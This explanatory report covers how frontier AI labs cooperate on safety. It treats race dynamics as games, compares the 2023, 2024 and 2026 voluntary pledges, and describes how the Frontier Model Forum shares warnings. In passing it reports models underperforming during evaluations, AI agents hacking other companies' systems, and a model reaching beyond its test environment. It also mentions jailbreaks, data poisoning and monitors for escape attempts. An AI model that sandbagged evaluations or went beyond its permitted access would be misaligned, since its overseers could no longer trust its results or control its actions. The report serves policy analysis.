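# Industry collaboration on AI safety and the transparency commitments of frontier labs

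## Frontier labs and why competitors would cooperate on safety

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2023, 2024 and 2026, the leading labs made voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish accounts of their safety work and share warnings with one another. These commitments are public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The labs also fund a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, to work together on safety and security. They compete hard for customers, staff and computing power, so it is not obvious why they would make such promises or keep them.

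The five developers discussed most often are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse Spark), and SpaceXAI, also known as xAI (Grok). All five were publishing or updating safety policies in mid-2026 as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's industry scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing safety measures with its top competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

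### The dangers and the basic terms

The frontier models these labs build are general-purpose systems that can write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover the same core dangers. A model might help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It might also copy itself to new computers and keep running there, or automate AI research. Some companies add chemical weapons, and some refer more broadly to loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system.

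The cyber danger is already real. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that the company restricted access to the model and started a programme, Project Glasswing, to help defenders patch the flaws.

Labs look for such abilities with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, an adversarial form of evaluation, testers try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the flaw. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent people from using a model's dangerous abilities. A lab can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Users can sometimes get past a safeguard by rephrasing a request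 or breaking it into smaller steps, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, describes combining several layers of safeguards.

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards. Labs that keep their weights private therefore have to guard against theft. Once a lab publishes its weights, it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

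### What outsiders cannot see

A lab knows what data it used, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests, but customers, researchers and governments often do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but notes that doing so can also hide bad practices, including the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders also cannot easily reproduce the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If costs kept growing about 3.5 times a year, as they have been, the largest training runs would exceed $1 billion by 2027.

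The gap is widest for models that a lab uses only internally, which can be more capable than anything it sells. To oversee them, a regulator would need to know what staff use them for, how they scored on evaluations and what has gone wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that much of this information overlaps with real trade secrets.

Full disclosure would still leave much unknown, because the labs' own tests are weak. Models sometimes underperform during evaluations, and good scores can hide bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

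Buyers who can recognise a safer product will pay more for it, and the extra revenue repays the cost of making it safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves. Buyers in that position cannot reward caution, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to judge safety when a failure may be catastrophic or irreversible.

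### Why caution can cost a lab its place

Testing takes time, and a lab that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not. A delay of a few weeks can hurt a lab's business when competitors release models so often. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a single newsletter issue from July 2026, covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta.

Economists had studied patent races for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), is an early formal treatment. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises the model, several teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team that lowers its safety improves its chance of finishing first, which gives its rivals a reason to lower theirs. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a similar contest in which careful developers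 spend resources on safety, while careless ones do not and also move faster.

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make careful development rational for a company that cares only about profit. They treated this assumption as a worst case and did not think it described real companies. They defined cooperation as each lab maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing on everything else. They also addressed the objection that drug companies race to market without generally racing to the bottom on safety. They explained that regulation, liability and customers had raised safety standards in older industries, but these pressures were weak for AI in 2019.

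### A game with two labs

To see the difficulty, suppose two labs each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut corners. Each cell of the table lists Lab A's payoff first.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A earns 3 by testing and 4 by cutting corners. If Lab B cuts corners, Lab A earns 1 by testing and 2 by cutting corners. Either way, Lab A earns 1 more by cutting corners. Lab B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

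If the labs promise each other that they will test, the payoffs stay the same. Even a lab that fully believes its rival will test does better by breaking its own promise, since it gets 4 instead of 3, so trust alone doesn't help in a single round.

A penalty can deter labs from cutting corners. Suppose a lab that cuts corners is caught with probability p and then loses F, for an expected loss of pF. If its rival tests, the lab gets 4 − pF from cutting corners and 3 from testing. If its rival cuts corners, the lab gets 2 − pF from cutting corners and 1 from testing. In both cases, the penalty deters when pF is greater than 1. F must exceed 4 if the chance of detection is one in four, but only 2 if it is one in two, so better detection can substitute for a harsher penalty.

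An F of 4 is large in this game, equal to everything a successful cheat earns. A company cannot lose more than it has, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) limits the penalty in its model accordingly, so that a developer caught being careless loses only its whole benefit from the market. Under that rule, a lab in the example would cut corners against an honest rival unless the chance of exposure were above 25 percent, or above 50 percent if the rival were careless. When outsiders can see little of what labs do, even the threat of losing everything may not deter a lab from cutting corners.

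### What repetition, reputation and verification change

Cooperation is more likely because labs release models repeatedly. Suppose each of two labs tests its models until the other skips testing, and then skips testing in every later round. The first lab to skip gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Continuing to test is then at least as good as skipping if the labs value each round at least half as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues argued more generally that repeated interaction gives companies a reason to build trust early and to fear retaliation. They warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, because one lab might pull far ahead before anyone could respond.

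Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the cheating, the cheat gains twice before the rival responds, so cooperation now requires the labs to value each round at at least about 71 percent of the one before. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a much richer model. The longer a firm can hide its internal capabilities, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain restraint.

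Because of reputation, a lab that cheats can face punishment from customers, recruits and governments as well as from its rival. But they can only punish breaches they find out about, and they have to agree on what counts as a breach. They could easily disagree, for example, about whether a lab has kept a promise to test "thoroughly". Verification, meaning that someone checks the evidence, helps with both problems. It raises p and shortens the time during which a lab can cheat unnoticed.

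In Ding's model, however, a lab that publishes proof of a dangerous capability helps defenders but also gives its competitor a clue about how far ahead the lab is, and the competitor may respond by speeding up. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often. Paying labs to report brings out more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes each warning more likely to cause the competitor to speed up. Even so, if a lab's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of a shared accident, its warnings reduce that risk overall.

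### Where the example misleads

A promise between two frontier labs does not bind the others, and each additional competitor is one more that may not reciprocate. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Past a critical market size in the model, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

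The labs are also unequal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people played a simplified race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, the race lasts at least five rounds, and each unsafe move adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Players responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe move. Company boards may behave differently from people in a laboratory game, but the result suggests that the lab in third place may be harder to cooperate with than the leader.

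Shared losses change the example most. Suppose one careless lab is enough to cause an accident, which lowers each lab's expected payoff by 2. A lone corner-cutter now gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by testing alongside its rival. If its rival cuts corners, a lab gets −1 by testing and 0 by cutting corners too. The game is now what game theorists call a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes, one where both labs test and one where neither does. A lab should test if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so a believable promise to test, which was useless in the original game, can now decide the outcome.

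A blog post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that the real race resembles a stag hunt. By its calculation, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that firms race when the risk is low, don't race when it is high, and may do either in between. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes competitors who race however large the catastrophe would be. Racing is also possible in a stag hunt, since holding back does not protect a lab from an accident that its rival causes. Much therefore depends on what the labs believe about the danger and about each other, and a lab that thinks the risk is tiny still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

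The example also assumes that moving fast benefits a developer. Askell and colleagues noted that companies that enter later can learn from a pioneer's spending and mistakes, and Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

### Other reasons to make a pledge

A voluntary commitment carries no fine, so companies need another reason to keep it. One is fear of regulation. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government rules, as Askell and colleagues observed, and a serious accident would make those rules more likely. An expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 specialists, expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash.

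Pledges also reassure customers, who cannot inspect the product themselves, so a company can benefit as much from appearing safe as from being safe. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Safety announcements can also be good advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", according to Ding.

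A lab that takes safety seriously can also recruit the many AI researchers who care about what their work will do to the world. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in 2024 largely because of a belief in the company's founding premise, that AGI should be in the hands of people who understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh left in 2026, worried about where that belief led. If employees think their own lab is the most responsible one, they start to see keeping it ahead as a safety measure, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.

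## What the companies have promised

Labs publish many statements about safety, and news reports tend to call all of them pledges, but only some are voluntary commitments.

For example, a company that says independent testing is important has stated a principle, which tells people what it values but not what it will do. If it then writes a rule that staff must send each new model to an outside tester, it has a policy, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. The policy becomes a commitment once the company publicly promises to follow it, because other people then have grounds to complain if it stops. An agreement with a testing firm is a contract, and the firm can sue over a breach, though the public usually can't. If a statute requires the test, the company has a legal duty, whether or not it agreed to one.

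The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company whose public claims deceive consumers, so a false promise may have legal consequences even if no law required the company to make it.

### How to judge a pledge

A company could make this pledge: "An outside laboratory will test whether each of our new flagship models can help with biological weapons. We will publish the results within 30 days of release or withdraw the model. This promise ends when a law requires the same test." No frontier lab has promised quite this, but the example has five features that make a pledge easy to judge.

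The commitment names a specific action, so people can tell whether the company has done it. It also sets a date, without which a company that had done nothing could always say the work was under way. The published results are evidence that the test took place, and withdrawal of the model is a consequence for failure. The last sentence states a condition that releases the company from the commitment.

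Any company would drop a promise in some circumstances. If it names those circumstances in advance as release conditions, outsiders can check whether they have come about. Release conditions can become loopholes when only the company can judge whether they hold.

In the two-lab game, evidence raises the chance that a lab is caught breaking its pledge, and a stated consequence raises what it loses if caught. A pledge with neither barely changes the lab's incentives, except that customers, staff and governments can quote it if they find out the lab broke it.

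### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth and last in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, which launched the same month the first seven signed, never joined.

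The companies promised to:

1. put their models through internal and external red-teaming, including for biological and cyber risks;
2. "work toward" sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments;
3. invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
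6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The promise to publish reports is the easiest to check, because anyone can see when a company releases a major new model without a report. It covers every significant public release within the scope of the commitments, and the companies said the reports would include the safety evaluations they had run. The promise to have outsiders look for flaws is also fairly concrete, because the companies named bounties, contests and prizes as the means.

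The promise to help with society's greatest challenges is so broad that it is hard to break. A company that sells a chatbot to hospitals has arguably kept it. The promise to "work toward" sharing information is nearly as loose, although the companies also said they would set up or join a forum for developing common standards. Five days after making these commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum.

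None of the eight promises has a deadline, and, as The Verge pointed out, a company that fails to follow through faces no punishment.

The promises cover less than the list suggests. Those about particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, and the companies gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The natural reading is that the frontier is fixed as of July 2023, in which case every leading model now exceeds it. But the companies wrote "current" frontier, so a company could argue that the frontier advances with each new release and that a model that only matches the best competitor is not covered. The red-teaming promise is also limited to major public releases, which excludes models that a lab uses only internally.

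The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nothing ties the commitments to the Biden administration, so its end in January 2025 did not release the companies from them. People could still disagree about how much a new law must cover to replace the commitments, and whether a state law can replace a promise made to the whole country.

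### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, go further. The sixteen initial signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Several had no part in the White House commitments, including France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia and others joined later.

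Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The promise specifies an action and a deadline, and anyone can verify it by checking whether the framework was on the company's website by that date.

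The companies also agreed on what the frameworks should contain. A company assesses the risks of a model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those levels and what it will do if they fall short. In the most demanding sentence of any of the pledges, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

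Because the promise covers development as well as deployment, it applies even to models that a lab never sells. On paper, it requires a company to give up a product it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on.

How much the commitment binds a company depends on who sets the threshold and who measures against it, and the company does both. For example, a lab might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to make ten times as many people capable of producing a dangerous pathogen. If its tests suggest that the figure is between five and twenty, it could add safeguards, estimate that the figure is now eight, and release the model. It would have kept its word, but another team with the same results might have estimated twelve and held the model back. The lab could also raise the threshold to twenty before it builds the next model. The companies said that trusted outsiders, including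 their home governments "as appropriate", should have input into the thresholds, but they did not give those outsiders a veto.

Under an exception to the transparency promise, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Both grounds are reasonable; a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen, for example, would itself be dangerous. But again, the company decides whether the exception applies. As in 2023, the text sets no penalty for breaking a promise, even the promise to stop.

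The next summits did not build on that promise. At the February 2026 summit in India, frontier labs and Indian developers voluntarily committed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and local contexts. These commitments may be useful, but they put no limit on dangerous models.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The next major safety pledge came from the White House of Donald Trump, who has opposed new restrictions on AI. In the preceding few months, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Meta had disclosed that a model reached beyond its test environment.

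The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg wrote and circulated the first draft, although Meta is one of the companies the accord is meant to restrain, and Huang gathered support. About a week after the dinner, the executives agreed on the text over lunch at the White House.

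Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Huang, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump posted the document on Truth Social. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI and does not refer to systems smarter than people.

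The text fills a single page, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company is to put in place "four layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
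2. an internal team that checks whether the controls are working and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether they are working;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, and added that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. That commitment makes the four layers a promise, not just advice to the industry, and makes it hard for the signatories to cite the lack of a law as a reason to stop.

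In some respects the accord improves on the 2023 commitments. It covers training, so it applies before a model reaches the public. It has outsiders examine the company's own controls, whereas the earlier promise of external red-teaming had them attack a model. It also makes part of the board responsible for what the outsiders find. Still, Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before.

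The recurring phrase "operating as intended" is a weak point because an auditor who checks for this is comparing a control with the company's own intention. Suppose a lab designs a monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, and it catches half. The lab could pass the audit with a control that most people would consider inadequate, depending on the auditor's standard, which the accord leaves open.

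The accord also leaves open which models count as frontier models, what makes an auditor independent, and whether the public will see any findings. Stan noted that it had no timeline or penalties when signed.

### Who stayed out and what the signatures mean

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch. Their reasons are unclear. They do not object to voluntary pledges in general, since both joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. The accord also does not cover Mistral or any of the Chinese developers. These gaps matter because each competitor outside an agreement makes restraint harder for those inside it.

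Trump signed the accord, called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

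The people involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of a slowdown, called it "a start", as did Zuckerberg. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, considered its goal achieved. If the accord is a first step, its vagueness can be fixed in the following months, but it will remain vague if it is the whole of American policy on the matter.

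Outside reactions were also divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but found that it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

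### The dates added in December

On December 3, 2026, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from the meeting. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and an independent board committee is to meet to review the company's compliance with the accord.

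This is an improvement. Before the meeting, a signatory with no auditor could say that it was still looking, but from January 1, any signatory without one will have missed the deadline.

The wording is firmer for some steps than for others. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to having in place" the minimum standards but only "will aim to have" the board committee meet. A company whose committee meets in March would miss that aim but could say that it had not broken a promise. The roadmap is the only item the companies agreed to announce, so outsiders may have to take a company's or the administration's word that it met the other deadlines.

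Some of the most important details are still missing. As Stan observed, companies must hire auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company sets its required "minimum" standards internally, so six companies could set six different minimums. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the deadlines as binding but noted that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them, in which case "binding" means little more than that the companies agreed to the dates.

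### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after that meeting, King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence. The king had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that convenes policy discussions, then ran further confidential talks, which produced ten principles. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", for human accountability and for fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

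It is unclear which companies, if any, have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to people who contributed to the principles, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) similarly says the guidelines were "developed with" the companies. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of the same companies signatories. Someone who helps write a text has not necessarily promised to follow it. In the foundation's announcement, George Osborne of OpenAI said that the company welcomed the principles, which is not a promise to follow them either.

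One way to test whether a principle is a commitment is to ask how a company could break it. It is hard to say what would breach "prudence at the frontier", because a lab that releases a model after a week of testing and a lab that waits a year can both call themselves prudent. Other parts have more substance, such as the principle that developers build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", as LaCasse reports. That wording would make it hard to defend a developer that knowingly hid a dangerous flaw.

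The Ditchley Foundation says that the aim of the principles is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and offers them as values and limits against which people might judge their choices. On that description, they are a statement of principle, not a further safety commitment by the frontier labs. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that although the principles carry no penalties, critics could later quote them back at the companies. A company could also turn one of them into a commitment by saying what it will do and when. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said at the launch that engineers now had to turn the principles into practice, which included making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

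### Is vagueness a fault?

There are decent reasons to keep a pledge loose. Exact wording goes out of date because AI changes quickly. The models that the 2023 signatories named as the frontier are now far behind it. Those signatories did promise to look at how models interact with other systems and whether they can copy themselves, but a promise specifically about models that hack into other people's systems came only in response to the incidents of 2026. A very exact promise can also lead a company to run only the listed tests and neglect a danger nobody had foreseen when the list was written.

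Loose wording also makes it easier to get rivals to sign. Amodei, who wants to slow frontier development, and Huang, whose company sells the chips that speed it up, both signed the accord. A detailed text on audit standards would probably not have been ready to sign within a week. The signed accord, a single page without dates, gave the administration something to build on, and about nine weeks later there was a page with five deadlines.

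The main counterargument is that careless labs will sign a promise as readily as careful ones if keeping it requires no change in behaviour, so a signature doesn't show which labs are careful. This is a serious problem if the race resembles a stag hunt, because labs then need evidence of their rivals' intentions. Vague pledges may also reduce the pressure on governments to act. Basu describes the accord as formalising self-regulation as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

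Vagueness does not guarantee wide support. Two of the largest technology companies declined to sign a very general one-page text. Sixteen companies from several continents signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to abandon a model altogether, though it surely helped that each company could set its own thresholds.

Companies need flexibility, but they can get much of it without vague wording. They could leave the choice of tests open and still set a date for publishing the results. They could also schedule a yearly review or state the conditions under which a promise lapses. The December deadlines are a modest example, since they let companies choose the controls but set dates for certain steps. Technical uncertainty seems unlikely to prevent a company from naming its auditor or saying what it will do if it misses a deadline.

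The table compares the pledges on the five features, with the December deadlines in a row of their own.

| Pledge | Specific action | Date | Evidence | Consequence for failure | Release conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments, July 2023** | Clear for model reports and flaw-finding rewards; loose for information sharing and social benefit | None | Published reports; little for most other promises | None | Lapse when similar regulation takes force; model-specific promises cover only models beyond the "current" frontier |
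| **Seoul commitments, May 2024** | Publish a safety framework; halt a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | February 2025 for the framework | The framework itself; for the halt, the company's own risk assessment | None | No general end; companies may withhold risky or commercially sensitive information |
| **White House accord, September 2026** | Four layers of controls and audits, with their standards left open | None | Reports to a board committee | None | None stated; companies committed whether or not a law requires it |
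| **Accord deadlines, December 2026** | Form a team, hire an auditor, announce a roadmap, set minimum standards, aim to hold a board review | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | A public roadmap; unclear for the other steps | None announced | None stated; the board review is only an aim |
| **Dumfries House Principles, December 2026** | Mostly values, such as prudence and fairness | None announced | None announced | No penalty; critics may quote the principles | None announced |

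## How companies share warnings and test each other's models

The pledges mostly concern what each company does with its own models. Practical cooperation between labs takes four forms. Labs share warnings about attacks and flaws, run their own evaluations on rivals' models, and jointly fund research by outsiders. A lab may also give other organisations early access to a powerful model so they can repair their software before attackers have similar tools.

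A lab that readily takes part in one form of safety collaboration may still refuse another, because the drawbacks differ a good deal. Sharing a warning may reveal a lab's own weakness, or how far ahead it is. Letting a competitor test its model risks an embarrassing result. Funding research costs only money, and so far not much of it, while providing early access can mean holding back a product that customers would pay for.

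### The Frontier Model Forum

The best-documented channel for warnings is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on July 26, 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members in his testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its work and announcements, shows no members joining later. When the Forum released a new rating system in November 2026, it quoted supporters from every member except Meta, though this doesn't show that Meta has left.

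All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. SpaceXAI signed the September accord but is not a member, and neither Mistral nor the Chinese developers are members. Capability alone probably doesn't explain these gaps. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a lab some months behind the leaders could still qualify for membership. Applicants also need a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute, and a lab can choose not to apply.

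The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Such bodies may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. The policy makes less difference in practice than it might seem to. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, which would favour the channel the Forum runs.

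Member companies fund and govern the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when it came to about $500,000 per member. Programmes took 55 percent of spending in one year and 61 percent in the other. The six board members each work for a member company, mostly in policy or public affairs. The founders also planned an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, but the report lists only the company representatives.

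A budget of that size can pay for a small staff who convene experts, write guidance and run a secure channel. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. These are recommendations, and a separate body to set standards is still being planned, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What the members agreed to share

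In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes its terms, though the text itself is not public. Information has to fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful material into the data used to train a model.
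- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab might pass on what it knows about an attacker, the attacker's methods, or technical traces such as suspicious internet addresses.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

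Suppose a researcher at one lab finds a prompt that gets its model to write working attack code. The lab may send the prompt to the other members through the Forum. A second lab tries the prompt on its own model, finds that it works, and adds a filter. Without the warning, the second lab might have learned of the flaw only after an attacker used it. The first lab loses little by sharing the prompt, particularly if it fixed its own model first.

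Only member firms may receive information under the agreement, which excludes governments, university researchers and non-member labs. Recipients may use the information only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, such as improving safeguards, building evaluations and preparing for incidents. In the example, the second lab could use the prompt to strengthen its filters but not to make its model better at programming.

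That line may be hard to enforce. One permitted use is "safe development", which includes generating artificial training data to close known safety gaps. A company could also learn something commercially useful from the material it receives, and outsiders cannot see how it used that material.

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property, and are meant to keep the companies within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. The Forum had already tried a simpler approach when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, arranging for researchers at other member firms to hear about them.

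Sharing is voluntary. The agreement gives members a safe way to send a warning, but the Forum has not described any duty or deadline to send one. A member that discovered a dangerous flaw and kept quiet would apparently be within its rights.

### What the first year produced

On February 16, 2026, nearly a year after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. Its *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests on cyber or biological subjects that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The May brief adds that the shared information led to concrete improvements at member firms.

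All of this is hard to assess because the Forum did not say how many warnings were shared or which companies sent them, and it described no specific flaw that a member fixed because of a warning. Its description would fit either six companies exchanging a few files a year or a steady flow of urgent warnings. It is sensible to keep the flaws secret, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category, or the typical time between a warning and a repair, without revealing how to exploit the flaws.

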